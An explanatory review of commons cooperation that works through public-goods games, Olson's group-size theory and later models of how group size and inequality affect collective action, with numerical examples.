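# Group size, inequality and power in commons cooperation

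## What a commons is, and how groups differ in size and equality

A commons is something that a group shares and that no member can easily keep the others from using, such as a village pasture, a fishing ground, an irrigation canal or the atmosphere. Each member gains by taking more or by leaving the upkeep to others, but when everybody does so, the group ends up worse off than it needed to be. Some groups avoid this and others do not, and social scientists have argued since the 1960s about how much of the difference comes from the number of members and how much from inequality among them. The economist Mancur Olson set the terms of the dispute in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by arguing that large groups mostly fail to serve their common interests. Scholars have since extended the debate from farmers and herders to firms in a cartel and states in an alliance. They have often misunderstood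 one another because "group size", "inequality" and "cooperation" each have several meanings.

### Common-pool resources, public goods and free riding

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) sorted goods by two properties. Subtractability is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Difficulty of exclusion is how hard it is to keep people from using the good. Food is a private good because it is highly subtractable and easy to withhold from people who have not paid. A theatre performance is also easy to withhold, but one more spectator takes little from the others, so Ostrom called it a toll good. The two types that matter here are both hard to withhold.

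A common-pool resource is hard to fence off, and each user's take reduces what is left for the others. *Sustainability and Common-Pool Resources* gives the example of a shared pasture, where the grass that one herder's animals eat is gone for the next herder's. A public good is a benefit that nobody in the group can be kept from enjoying once it exists, whoever paid for it. With some public goods, such as an emergency broadcast, one person's use also takes nothing from another's. The line between the two types is not sharp, and the number of users can change which type a good is. A very large pasture with a few animals on it is in practice a public good, since no herder notices the others, but it becomes a common-pool resource as the herds grow.

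Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without bearing a share of its cost. Suppose all but one of the households on a private lane pay a contractor to clear the snow. The household that doesn't pay is free riding if it drives on the cleared lane all winter.

Restraint in using a common-pool resource is a public good for its users, so taking too much from a pasture is a failure to provide a public good, just as paying too little for a snowplough is. Suppose ten fishers share a bay, and one of them leaves 100 kilograms of young fish in the water. By next season these have grown to 150 kilograms, which the ten catch in equal parts. The fisher who held back has given up 100 kilograms and got 15 in return. The other nine have gained 135 kilograms without holding back, and the one who did cannot keep it from them. The group as a whole is 50 kilograms better off. Olson made the same point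 about firms. A firm that cuts its output to hold up the price bears the whole loss of sales, while every firm in the industry gets the higher price, so each firm would like the others to do the cutting.

Common-pool resources and public goods also share remedies. *Appropriating the Commons* (National Research Council, 2002), a theoretical treatment of people who care about fairness and reciprocity, finds that letting members talk to or punish one another lowers the take from a common-pool resource and raises contributions to a public good. But one fisher can catch the fish that another spared, whereas nobody can use up a broadcast. Restraint is a public good in that nobody can be shut out of its benefit, but that benefit is limited in quantity.

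### The linear public-goods game

Experimenters study these situations with a simple game. Each member of a group receives an endowment, meaning a sum that the member may keep or contribute to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies what is in the pot and pays it out to all members equally, whether or not they put anything in. Each member's payoff is then

payoff = endowment − contribution + MPCR × total contributions

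where MPCR, the marginal per capita return, is what each member gets back when one member puts one more unit into the pot. The game is "linear" because the last unit contributed returns as much as the first.

The classroom version in CORE Econ's *Public goods game* has four players with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. A token kept is worth one token to its owner. A token contributed returns 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in all, of which the contributor gets 0.4 and the other three share 1.2. If every player either contributes all 20 tokens or contributes none, there are five possible outcomes:

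| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Payoff of a contributor | Payoff of a free rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

The group optimum, the outcome with the highest total, is for everybody to contribute everything, which yields 128 tokens, against 80 if nobody contributes. But each player does better by keeping their own tokens. If the other three contribute everything, a player gets 32 by joining them and 44 by keeping the tokens. If the others contribute nothing, the player gets 8 by contributing everything and 20 by keeping the tokens. The difference is 12 whatever the others contribute, because a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one contributed.

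A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only one here is for nobody to contribute. Everybody would prefer the bottom row of the table to the top row, but a player who moves away from the top row alone drops from 20 to 8. This dilemma exists only for some values of the MPCR. If the MPCR were 1 or more, players would get back at least one token for each token they contributed, and there would be no dilemma. If it were below 0.25, each token contributed would return less than one token to the four players together, and the group would do best to contribute nothing.

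Repeating the game does not by itself change the selfish prediction. Students play CORE Econ's version for ten rounds. In the last round there is no future to protect, so a selfish player contributes nothing; knowing this, such a player has no reason to contribute in the ninth round either, and so on back to the start. The argument needs a known last round. When the players expect the game to go on indefinitely, equilibria with positive contributions become possible, because each player can make later contributions depend on what the others have done. (Real players, as the laboratory evidence shows, often contribute even in games with a fixed end.)

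### Two meanings of "a larger group"

If a group grows from four players to forty, there are two natural assumptions about what happens to the marginal per capita return (MPCR), and calling the group "larger" doesn't specify which one applies.

One answer is that the MPCR stays at 0.4. This fits a good that members can share without loss, such as a weather forecast. With forty players instead of four, each contributed token returns 16 tokens to the group instead of 1.6, and if everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 320 tokens instead of 32. The other answer is that each contributed token still returns 1.6 tokens to the group, now divided among forty players. This fits a good that comes in a limited amount, such as a catch of fish. The MPCR drops to 0.04, and full contribution still leaves each player with 32 tokens.

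| | 4 players | 40 players, MPCR held fixed | 40 players, group's return held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPCR | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Return to the whole group per token | 1.6 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Cost to a player of contributing one token | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Payoff if all contribute everything | 32 | 320 | 32 |
| Fewest contributors who come out ahead together | 3 | 3 | 26 |

The bottom row shows how many players must contribute all their tokens for each of them to end up with more than the 20 tokens they would have if nobody contributed. With the MPCR fixed, three are enough, no matter how many others contribute nothing. With the group's return fixed, 26 of the 40 players must contribute. The standard prediction for all three columns is that strictly selfish players contribute nothing. But if people respond at all to the size of the sacrifice or the number of partners they need, the columns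 describe very different problems.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) gave the two cases the names that experimenters still use. A "pure numbers" effect is the effect of group size with the MPCR held fixed, and a crowding effect is one that comes through a falling MPCR. *Group size effects in public goods provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) had already found that larger groups did worse when the return to each member fell, but not when only the number of members changed. Much of the later disagreement about group size arises because researchers have different effects in mind.

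Olson drew a similar distinction, but between kinds of groups. Firms that benefit from a high price want their rivals to leave the industry, because only so many units will sell at that price. A lobbying association welcomes new members, because they can share the costs and usually don't reduce the benefit to others. Olson called the firms' good "exclusive" and the association's "inclusive", and attributed the difference to what economists call jointness of supply, the degree to which a good costs the same however many people enjoy it. Most shared resources fall between the two. When farmers clear silt from a canal, an extra household downstream doesn't make the clearing less useful, but it wants a share of the water.

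Group size also depends on whom one counts. If 500 households may gather wood in a forest and 60 of them come to the meetings, the group has 500 members for the purpose of studying free riding, because the other 440 households benefit from whatever the 60 achieve. A researcher who counts only the 60 is measuring participation, which may be partly a result of cooperation rather than a cause of it. Olson at one point used "size" to mean the number of members multiplied by how much the good is worth to each. In his example of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate, the "size" of the group is the assessed value of all their property.

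### How members differ, and how to measure concentration

Heterogeneity is any difference among members that bears on cooperation. Two groups of ten can be unequal in quite separate ways:

- Members may differ in wealth, and so in their endowment for the shared task. One herder owns 200 cattle and the neighbour four.
- They may differ in what they get out of the good. Olson's case is the owner of vast estates, who saves more from a cut in property tax than the owner of a cottage.
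- They may differ in productivity, so that the same effort achieves more in some hands. A mason's day of work on a broken sluice does more than a clerk's.
- They may differ in position. Head-enders, the farmers near the source of an irrigation canal, take water first, and tail-enders at its far end get what is left.
- Some have outside options. A fisher who can take a job in town has less to lose if the fishery collapses.
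- They may differ in identity: language, religion, caste, or political conviction.
- Some have power over others, like a village head who decides whose turn it is to draw water and can fine those who object.

The effect of one of these differences can depend on another. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, describe a linear game for two players in which one has 36 tokens and the other 12, and the two split the pot evenly. When each contributed token becomes 1.6 in the pot, full contribution by both leaves each with 38.4, a gain of 2.4 tokens for the rich player and 26.4 for the poor player. If the poor player's tokens are instead worth 1.9 in the pot and the rich player's 1.3, full contribution leaves each with 34.8. The rich player started with 36, and so would do better if nobody cooperated. If the productivities are reversed,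 each ends with 42. The wealth gap is the same in all three cases, so whether the rich player gains from full cooperation depends on how productive each player's tokens are.

Concentration is the extent to which a few members hold most of something. A convenient measure is the effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If three members hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so the effective number is about 2.2. The group is as concentrated as one with 2.2 equal members would be. Three members with a third each have an effective number of exactly 3, and the number falls towards 1 as one member comes to hold nearly everything.

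The effective number has two weaknesses. It depends on what is being shared, so a group may have an effective number of 2 by land and 8 by votes. It also hides the shape of the distribution. Shares of 50, 46 and 4 per cent and shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent both give an effective number of about 2.2, but the two largest shares are nearly equal in the first group, while the largest is twice the next in the second. For some questions about cooperation, the largest share matters more than the effective number.

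### Whether, how much, and who pays

The question of whether inequality helps cooperation can mean three things, which Olson's analysis treats separately: whether the group provides any of the good, how close it comes to the best level, and how the members divide the cost. A group can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Suppose three farms behind a river bank get 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the benefit of raising it. The first metre is worth 100 to the three farms together, the second 60, the third 40 and the fourth 20. Each metre costs 35. The largest farm's share of the benefit is 60 for the first metre, 36 for the second and 24 for the third, so its owner, acting alone, will build only two metres. This follows Olson's rule that a single member keeps contributing until their own share of the extra benefit no longer covers the extra cost. Neither of the smaller farmers would have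 paid for even one metre alone, and once they have two metres for free, they have no reason to add a third.

Whether the group succeeded depends on the measure. It has a flood bank, so it succeeded if the test is whether any of the good exists. The best height for the three farms together is three metres, since the third metre would be worth 40 and cost 35, but the bank is only two thirds of that height. Even so, the farms have a net gain of 90 out of a possible 95. The largest farm bears the whole cost and receives 60 per cent of the benefit. Three researchers who looked separately at whether the bank exists, how high it is, and its costs and benefits could report three different effects of inequality from the same river.

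The type of game also determines which of these questions researchers can answer. In the linear game, every token adds a little to the good, so groups differ mostly in how much they provide. With three contributors and one free rider, the four players in CORE Econ's game together gain 36 tokens more than if nobody contributed, three quarters of the 48 they could have gained. In a threshold game, the group gets no good until contributions reach a set level, just as a half-built bridge is useless.

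Wang and colleagues also use a threshold version. In the simplest case, two players have 24 tokens each, and both receive 20 more if together they contribute at least 24. Neither would contribute all 24 alone for a reward of 20. But any division of the 24 in which neither contributes more than 20, such as 12 and 12 or 5 and 19, is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who gives less loses the reward and one who gives more gains nothing from the extra. All these divisions leave the pair with a total of 64 tokens instead of 48, so the players can disagree only about how to divide the contribution.

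## Theory of group size: Olson's argument and its critics

In the flood-bank example, the owner of the largest farm builds two metres alone because the farm's 60 per cent share of the benefit is more than the cost. Olson turned this kind of calculation into a general theory. He concluded that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of the best supply of a shared good, and the less likely it is to get any at all. Most of his critics accept the algebra but ask how costs and benefits change as a group grows, and whether its members decide independently.

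### Olson's condition

Call the value of some amount of the good to the whole group V, its total cost C, and one member's share of the group's gain F. A member who pays for everything gets F × V and spends C. Paying alone is worthwhile when

F > C / V

that is, when the member's share of the gain is larger than the cost divided by the group's gain. If a good costs a fifth of what it is worth to the group, anyone who gets more than a fifth of the benefit comes out ahead by buying it for everybody.

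In the table below, only the ownership of the land changes. Each metre of the flood bank still costs 35, and the four possible metres are worth 100, 60, 40 and 20 to all the farms together.

| Farms behind the bank | Largest share of the benefit | Metres built if owners act alone | Net gain to all farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 3 | 95 |
| Two equal | 50% | 1 | 65 |
| Ten equal | 10% | 0 | 0 |
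| Ten, of which one is large | 60% | 2 | 90 |

Ten farmers with equal shares of the benefit build nothing. The first metre would cost 35 and return only 10 to whoever built it, so the group forgoes a possible gain of 95. If one of the ten receives 60 per cent of the benefit, the group gets two metres, because their cost of 70 is 44 per cent of their total value of 160, which is less than that farmer's share.

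Olson expected the first unit of most shared goods to be unusually expensive, because people may have to set up an organisation first. Suppose the farmers need a survey costing 30 before they can build. Once work had begun, the large owner would still want two metres. But with the survey included, two metres cost 100 and are worth 96 to that owner, who therefore builds nothing.

Only the sole owner in the table builds to the best height. The others ignore the value each metre gives their neighbours, which is why Olson expected too little provision even in small groups. He thought the shortfall would grow as the largest member's share shrank. In a group of equals, that share shrinks whenever somebody joins. The largest share is bigger in an unequal group than in an equal group of the same size, so he expected unequal groups to do better.

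Members can remove the shortfall by splitting the cost of each extra unit in the same proportions as its benefit. The 60 per cent owner would then pay 21 towards the third metre and gain 24 from it, and every smaller owner would gain too. Olson used farm tenancies to show what happens when costs are not shared this way. A tenant who pays for all the labour and fertiliser but keeps only part of the crop will use less of both than would be best for tenant and landlord together.

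### "Exploitation" and its limits

In the unequal group of ten, the large owner pays 70 and gets 96, while the other nine pay nothing and get 64 between them. Olson called this "exploitation" of the great by the small, because the largest member bears a share of the cost out of proportion to his share of the benefit. Olson intended no moral judgement by the word, and the large owner is still 26 better off than if nobody had built.

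Olson qualified the claim in his footnotes, and one caveat concerns income. The owner who paid for the bank has less money left and so values money more, while neighbours who got the bank free are in effect richer and may want more protection than they have. Both effects tend to shift some of the cost onto the smaller members.

He also admitted that he had assumed independent behaviour, whereas people in small groups can bargain. He thought bargaining would usually change little. A large member can threaten to provide less unless the small ones contribute, but carrying out the threat would hurt him more than them, so they need not believe him. The most he could get from a small member may also not be worth the trouble.

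This answer holds if the large owner threatens to build nothing, since he would then lose 26 and each small owner about 7. It is much weaker if he threatens to leave out only the second metre. He would lose 36 in protection but save 35 in building costs, a net loss of 1, while the nine others would lose 24 between them. A member always loses least by withholding the last unit he buys, so large members may have more bargaining power than Olson allowed.

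### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by whether any member would pay alone and, if not, whether the others would notice one member's failure to contribute.

A privileged group has at least one member who gains by providing some of the good alone. The pair of equal farms and the unequal group of ten are both privileged. Olson presumed that such a group would get the good without any organisation, though he allowed for exceptions. For example, each of the two equal owners might refuse to build in the mistaken belief that the other would. Olson doubted that they would keep making that mistake forever.

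In an intermediate group, no member gains by paying for the good alone, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes. The ten equal farms could be such a group. Four of them could split the cost of the first metre, each paying 8.75 for a benefit of 10. If one dropped out, the other three would face a cost of 35 for a joint benefit of 30 and would probably give up, so each of the four has a reason to stay. But each of the ten would rather be one of the six that pay nothing. Olson held that an intermediate group might or might not provide the good, but could never do so without some coordination.

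A latent group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other. If 1,000 equal farms shared the same total benefit, the first metre would be worth 0.1 to each, and more than 350 farms would have to split the cost to come out ahead. Olson was certain that such a group would get nothing without "selective incentives", meaning rewards only for those who contribute or punishments only for those who do not. He observed that, even with the force of patriotism, no major modern state has financed itself by voluntary contributions instead of taxes. Larger groups also cost more to organise because somebody has to find, persuade and bargain with more people.

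The boundary between intermediate and latent groups depends on whether members notice each other's contributions, not on a fixed group size. Olson defined noticeability by the information members actually have, so a latent group could become intermediate without shrinking if it published a list of who has paid.

### What changes when the cost is fixed

The example of 1,000 farms assumes that the bank has the same total value however many farms share it, so each newcomer reduces the others' benefit. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Oliver and Marwell argued that Olson's conclusion about size depends on an assumption of this kind. They wrote that the conclusion is clearly right only when the cost of providing the good rises in proportion to the number who share it.

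Their example of such a good is a set of computer terminals open to all members of a university department. If half the members want to work at any moment, a department of 10 needs 5 terminals and one of 100 needs 50. A member who buys a $500 terminal raises their chance of finding one free by a tenth in the small department and by a hundredth in the large one. The purchase is therefore worthwhile only if the buyer values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or $50,000 in the large one.

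With pure jointness of supply, the cost is the same however many people benefit, and the number of other beneficiaries does not affect anyone's decision whether to pay. Oliver and Marwell considered the fee for linking a computer centre to BITNET, an early academic network. They supposed that one user in a hundred has both the interest and the grant money to pay the whole fee, and that such users are scattered at random among centres. The chance that a centre with n users has at least one such user is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

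| Users at the centre | Expected number able and willing to pay | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

A second calculation concerns a $125 software package that everybody at a centre can use. The average user is willing to give $5. If all users are alike, it takes 25 of them to buy the package, whatever the size of the centre. If they differ, fewer than 25 of the most willing can cover the price. Oliver and Marwell compared a normal distribution, in which as many people are above the average as below it, with a moderately skewed one, in which a few people are willing to give far more than the rest. They describe both as having a standard deviation of $1.

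| Users at the centre | Contributors needed, all alike | Normal distribution | Skewed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

A larger centre is likely to have more people at the generous end of the range, so it needs a smaller critical mass. The critical mass is the smallest set of interested and well-resourced members who can provide the good for everyone. In the normal case, however, differences among members reduce the number of contributors more than size does. These differences cut the number from 25 to 20 at the smallest centre, and a hundredfold increase in users removes only four more.

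Both calculations count the people able and willing to pay but leave out how they would find one another. Oliver and Marwell considered this a real obstacle. The five people in a city who would each give $1 million to a geology museum would probably never meet if they had only random acquaintances. But very rich people tend to know other very rich people, and residents who would lose their homes to a new road live near one another along its path. Ties among the likely contributors matter far more than their ties to the other beneficiaries.

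### Accelerating and decelerating returns

What a critical mass can achieve also depends on the production function, the relation between total contributions and the amount of the good. Oliver and Marwell distinguish two shapes in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, their 2001 retrospective on the theory they began publishing with Ruy Teixeira in 1985. Each contribution adds less than the one before when the function is decelerating, and more when it is accelerating.

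The flood bank has decelerating returns, since each metre of height is worth less than the one below it. Goods like this are easy to start providing but hard to finish, because a few interested people provide the first units and everybody else then has a good reason to free ride.

If the order is reversed, so that successive metres are worth 20, 40, 60 and 100, the obstacle moves to the beginning. A full bank costs 140 and is worth 132 to the owner with 60 per cent, who will not build it alone. But the other nine farms would gain 88. If they promised only 9 between them, the large owner would gain by paying the remaining 131. With accelerating returns, people therefore have less reason to contribute alone and more reason to make an agreement. Early contributors can also make it worthwhile for others to join, because later contributions achieve more.

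In Oliver and Marwell's models, differences in how much members wanted the good generally improved the outcome. Differences in resources sometimes helped too, but extreme ones could do harm. Oliver and Marwell concluded that "there are no general principles of collective action", and that researchers have to specify the kind of action before asking how group size affects it.

### Groups that compete with one another

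A lobby or political party usually has opponents, and its success depends on doing more than they do. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray modelled several groups competing for a prize that only one can win. A group's chance of winning is its share of the groups' total effort. Each member decides how much effort to make, taking everyone else's effort as given.

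The prize may be public within the winning group, like a shorter working day, or private, like a sum of money that the members divide equally. It may also be a mixture. With a private prize, a group that quadruples in size leaves each member with a quarter of the former reward, and members will cut their efforts. The total may still rise, depending on how quickly extra effort becomes more costly:

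- If the cost rises with effort to the power of 1.5, each member cuts back to a sixteenth, and the group's total falls to a quarter.
- If it rises with the square of effort, each cuts back to a quarter, and the total stays the same.
- If it rises with the cube, each cuts back to a half, and the total doubles.

These figures leave out how rival groups respond, which changes the size of the effects but not their direction. Esteban and Ray proved that when the cost of effort rises faster than the square of effort, larger groups win more often even if the prize is entirely private. When the cost rises more slowly than the square but faster than effort itself, larger groups win more often if enough of the prize is public. The public share required falls towards zero as the rate at which the cost rises approaches that of the square.

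Esteban and Ray thought people normally find each further contribution to a cause harder to make than the last, because their time is limited, and so is their money if they cannot borrow freely. This assumption fits rich people who write cheques less well than poorer people who give time, so Esteban and Ray expected lobbies of the rich to be narrower. If the prize is entirely private, the members of a larger group always end up with less each, even if their group is more likely to win, whereas if it is entirely public they end up with more.

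Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011), in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, added that a group's influence may depend on how many people supply its effort. For example, 100,000 people demonstrating for one hour may affect politicians differently from 10,000 demonstrating for ten hours. In their model, every member of the winning group enjoys the prize in full and each unit of effort costs the same. An extra member leaves the group's chance of winning unchanged if members value the prize equally, spreading the same effort over more people does not change the group's influence, and doubling everybody's effort doubles that influence. If any of these conditions fails, an extra member can raise or lower the group's chance of winning.

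### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The arguments so far assume that members' contributions add up, but the economist Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that they need not. The group gets the smallest amount that any member provides under a weakest-link rule, and the largest under a best-shot rule.

A dyke around an island, with each farmer responsible for one stretch, is a weakest-link good, because the sea comes in at the lowest point. A farmer who neglects his stretch floods his own land along with everybody else's, so he cannot free ride on his neighbours' work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer therefore expected the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and their results matched. The farmers' difficulty is trust, because a farmer who expects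 a neighbour to stop at one metre has no reason to build his own stretch any higher.

Weakest-link goods are much harder to provide in large groups. If each farmer has a 99 per cent chance of keeping up his stretch of the dyke, the whole dyke holds with a probability of 90 per cent for ten farmers, 37 per cent for 100 and less than 0.01 per cent for 1,000. The calculation is the same as in the BITNET example, except that the one person in a hundred can spoil the good rather than pay for it. Inequality also hurts, because the stretch kept by the poorest or least interested farmer limits the protection everyone gets. A rich neighbour may do better to repair that farmer's stretch than to improve his own.

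Best-shot goods need only one good effort. If a single working design for a new pump would serve a whole valley, one farmer should pay for it and the rest should copy it. A larger group is more likely to contain somebody able to do this, and inequality can help by making it obvious who should. Among equals, each waits for the others, which is known as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the design is worth 1 to each farmer and costs its maker 0.5. In the equilibrium where all farmers volunteer with the same probability, two farmers each volunteer half the time and get the design 75 per cent of the time. Ten farmers each volunteer about 7 per cent of the time and get it only 54 per cent of the time. Oliver and Marwell's BITNET calculation has the same problem, because a centre with ten willing payers could still go without a connection if they could not agree on which of them should pay.

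Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, studied a good that survives only if no more than a fixed number of members shirk. For example, a hacker might attack an organisation only when enough employees have been careless. If the burden of cooperating is small enough, there is a stable state in which the proportion of members who cooperate rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows. But members' expected payoff in that state falls as the group grows. The state also becomes harder to reach, because the proportion of shirkers at the start must be smaller, approaching zero.

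### Which of Olson's claims survive

Olson had noticed the fixed-cost case on which Oliver and Marwell built, but dismissed it in a footnote as "surely empirically trivial". If one member already pays for a good and millions join without adding to its cost, he wrote, the group still has the good. But the provider has no reason to buy more of it, while the best amount rises with every newcomer. Suppose the flood bank also sheltered a second set of farms, identical to the first, at no extra cost. The best height would rise from three metres to four, but the owner who built two metres would still stop at two. In this case, Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of the best level holds, but his claim that they are less likely to get any of the good does not. Such goods seem more common than his footnote implies, since lobbying for a law usually costs about the same however many people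 the law will benefit, and Olson himself thought that most of the goods he was studying had a large measure of jointness.

Even slight crowding can restore the stronger claim when groups become very large. Suppose a member of a group of ten would gain twice what the good costs, and each doubling of the membership cuts each member's benefit by 5 per cent. After fourteen doublings, at about 160,000 members, that member would gain less than the good costs. A newcomer with a stronger interest might still provide it, so the result depends on whether crowding reduces benefits faster than growth brings in people with larger stakes.

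Olson's treatment of large groups is most questionable when members meet repeatedly. If the public-goods game from the previous section has no known last round, players could all contribute until somebody fails to, and then never contribute again. In the four-player version, a player who stops contributing gains 12 tokens at once and loses 12 in every later round. Cooperation holds if players give each round at least half the weight of the one before it, a minimum called the critical discount factor. With forty players and the marginal per capita return still at 0.4, this factor falls to 0.04, because a player who stops gains 12 but loses 300 in every later round. If the group's return per token instead stays at 1.6, each player's return shrinks to 0.04 and the critical discount factor rises, but only to 0.62. It never exceeds 0.625, however large the group becomes.

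Group size alone therefore does not make cooperation impossible, even when a fixed return is shared among more people. But this calculation assumes that all the players notice a single defection and stop contributing in response. In a latent group, by Olson's definition, nobody would notice. The threat is also crude, because a single lapse ends cooperation for everybody, and a lapse, even an accidental one, becomes more likely as the group grows.

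## Theory of inequality: when a rich member helps and when inequality blocks agreement

In Olson's example, a large landowner raises the flood bank because he receives so much of the benefit. A rich member may also have more money to contribute, easier access to credit or a better living available elsewhere, and each of these affects cooperation differently. In some economic models, inequality does not affect the shared good. In others, a small increase in inequality destroys a fishery, and a larger increase partly restores it.

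### The neutrality theorem

Warr proved in 1983 that moving income among people who all contribute to a public good leaves the total they provide unchanged. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended the result and showed that larger transfers, which change who contributes, also change the total.

Suppose two neighbours have 90 between them and pay for street lighting by voluntary gifts. Each wants to maximise their own private spending multiplied by total spending on lighting. Each therefore gives until their private spending equals the total spent on lighting, or gives nothing if their private spending is already lower than that.

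| Incomes | Gifts | Total lighting | Private spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 45 | 15 and 15 | 30 | 30 and 30 |
| 50 and 40 | 20 and 10 | 30 | 30 and 30 |
| 60 and 30 | 30 and 0 | 30 | 30 and 30 |
| 70 and 20 | 35 and 0 | 35 | 35 and 20 |
| 90 and 0 | 45 and 0 | 45 | 45 and 0 |

When 5 passes from one neighbour to the other in the first row, the one who receives it gives 5 more and the one who loses it gives 5 less, so both end up where they began. Transfers stop being neutral once incomes reach 60 and 30, where the poorer neighbour's gift falls to zero. Beyond that point the poorer neighbour cannot give any less, while the richer one puts half of any extra income into lighting. The 45 in the last row is the efficient amount of lighting for two people with these tastes, but the poorer neighbour has nothing apart from the lighting.

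Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the literature that followed. They note that contributors with the same tastes end up equally well off however unequal their incomes are, as in the first three rows. They also report Cornes and Sandler's finding that a transfer from people who give nothing can benefit everyone, including those who pay it.

For example, suppose one rich resident has 100 and twenty poor residents have 10 each, with the same tastes as before. The rich resident buys 50 of lighting and the poor residents buy none. If each poor resident gives 1 to the rich resident, who then has 120 and buys 60 of lighting, each poor resident's score rises from 10 × 50 = 500 to 9 × 60 = 540. But a poor resident who gave 1 when no one else did would score about 455, so the twenty have a collective-action problem of their own. With eleven or fewer poor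 residents, the same transfer would leave the poor residents worse off.

Neutrality depends on strong assumptions. A unit given by one neighbour must fully replace a unit given by the other, and every contributor must face the same cost. Nobody may lose more income than they were giving. People must also decide independently and care only about the total, without enjoying the giving itself. Faias and colleagues explain that if people do enjoy giving, moving income towards the person who cares more about the total raises the total. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* adds that neutrality fails when contributors take into account how their gifts change the relative prices of other goods.

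### Land that the poor cannot buy

The theorem also assumes that people can turn their wealth into contributions as easily as into anything else. In a village, the contribution is often labour, and a farmer short of land cannot turn labour into more land. Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2007), in *Wealth inequality and collective action*, therefore modelled people who own different amounts of a private input, such as land, and cannot trade it. These people combine it with a collective input, such as irrigation water, which is worth more to those with more land.

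Suppose two farms total 100 hectares and use the same canal. Each farm's harvest is the fourth root of its land multiplied by the square root of the two farmers' total work on the canal. A unit of work costs as much as a unit of harvest is worth.

| Land | Work on the canal | Harvest of both farms | Harvest minus work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.77 | 7.07 | 5.30 |
| 70 and 30 | 2.09 | 7.57 | 5.48 |
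| 100 and 0 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

More work gets done on the canal when land is unequal, as Olson expected, because the larger farmer does all of it and has more land to water. But inequality also gives more land to the farmer for whom an extra hectare adds least to the harvest. The first effect is stronger when the farmers own 70 and 30 hectares, and the second is stronger when one owns all 100. In the middle row the owner of 70 hectares nets 2.09 and the owner of 30 nets 3.38, which is an extreme case of Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small.

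Bardhan and colleagues found that combined surplus is highest when wealth is equal among contributors and equal among non-contributors. Some inequality between the two groups is best if one person's actions affect the others strongly enough. With decreasing returns, moving a hectare from a larger contributing farmer to a smaller one increases total work, because the smaller farmer adds more than the larger one withdraws. With a common-pool resource, the same response increases total extraction, so inequality reduces overuse. If returns are constant, neutrality holds again and the distribution of wealth among contributors does not matter.

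### Unequal shares in a joint project

In the canal example, one farmer's work can replace the other's entirely. Ray, Baland and Dagnelie (2007), in *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects*, asked how far Olson's argument depends on this. In their model, people who are identical except for their fixed shares of a project's output decide independently how hard to work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one person's effort replaces another's. It is infinite when efforts add up, like money in a lobbying fund, and zero under a weakest-link rule, as with the island dyke.

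The table shows two partners' total gain, which is output minus effort. Output is 20 times the square root of total effort in the first case, 20 times the sum of the square roots of each partner's effort in the second, and 20 times the square root of the smaller effort in the third.

| Shares of the output | Efforts add up | Elasticity of 2 | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 75 | 150 | 50 |
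| 70% and 30% | 91 | 142 | 42 |
| 100% and 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When output depends on the partners' total effort, only the partner with the larger share works, and a sole owner works the best amount. At an elasticity of 2, output is 200 however the partners split it. Equal shares produce it with the least effort, because they give both partners the same reason to work, and each partner's first hours achieve more than later ones. Under the weakest-link rule, the partner with the smaller share limits how much both work.

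Ray and colleagues proved that equal shares are best for groups of any size when the elasticity is 2 or lower. If effort becomes more tiring the longer it lasts, equality remains best at somewhat higher elasticities. Above the threshold, a large enough group does better if only some members receive shares. Simulations suggested that giving everything to one member, Olson's case, is best only at elasticities of about 3 or more. Ray and colleagues left open which elasticities are typical, but thought that many shared farming tasks involve efforts that depend on one another. For example, one farmer's weeding achieves little if weeds spread back from the neighbours' fields.

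### Commons without rules

When the problem is overuse of a common-pool resource rather than provision of a good, constraining some users might help. Baland and Platteau (1997) argue this in *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons* for users who need credit to buy boats or equipment. If lenders move credit from some users to others, those who lose it take less from the resource. The rest take more, but extra effort brings in less and less, so total extraction falls.

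Baland and Platteau still judged the overall effect of inequality on unregulated commons ambiguous. Aggarwal and Narayan (2000), in *Does Inequality Lead to Greater Efficiency in the Use of Local Commons?*, gave one reason to doubt the optimistic case. They modelled two landowners who draw on the same groundwater and must pay for wells before pumping. A deep well keeps working after a neighbour's shallower one has run dry, so a landowner with cheap credit may drill deeper than pumping alone would justify, to drive the other out. In the model, moderate inequality in the cost of credit left less water in the ground than equality did, and the stock came near its best level only when inequality was fairly high.

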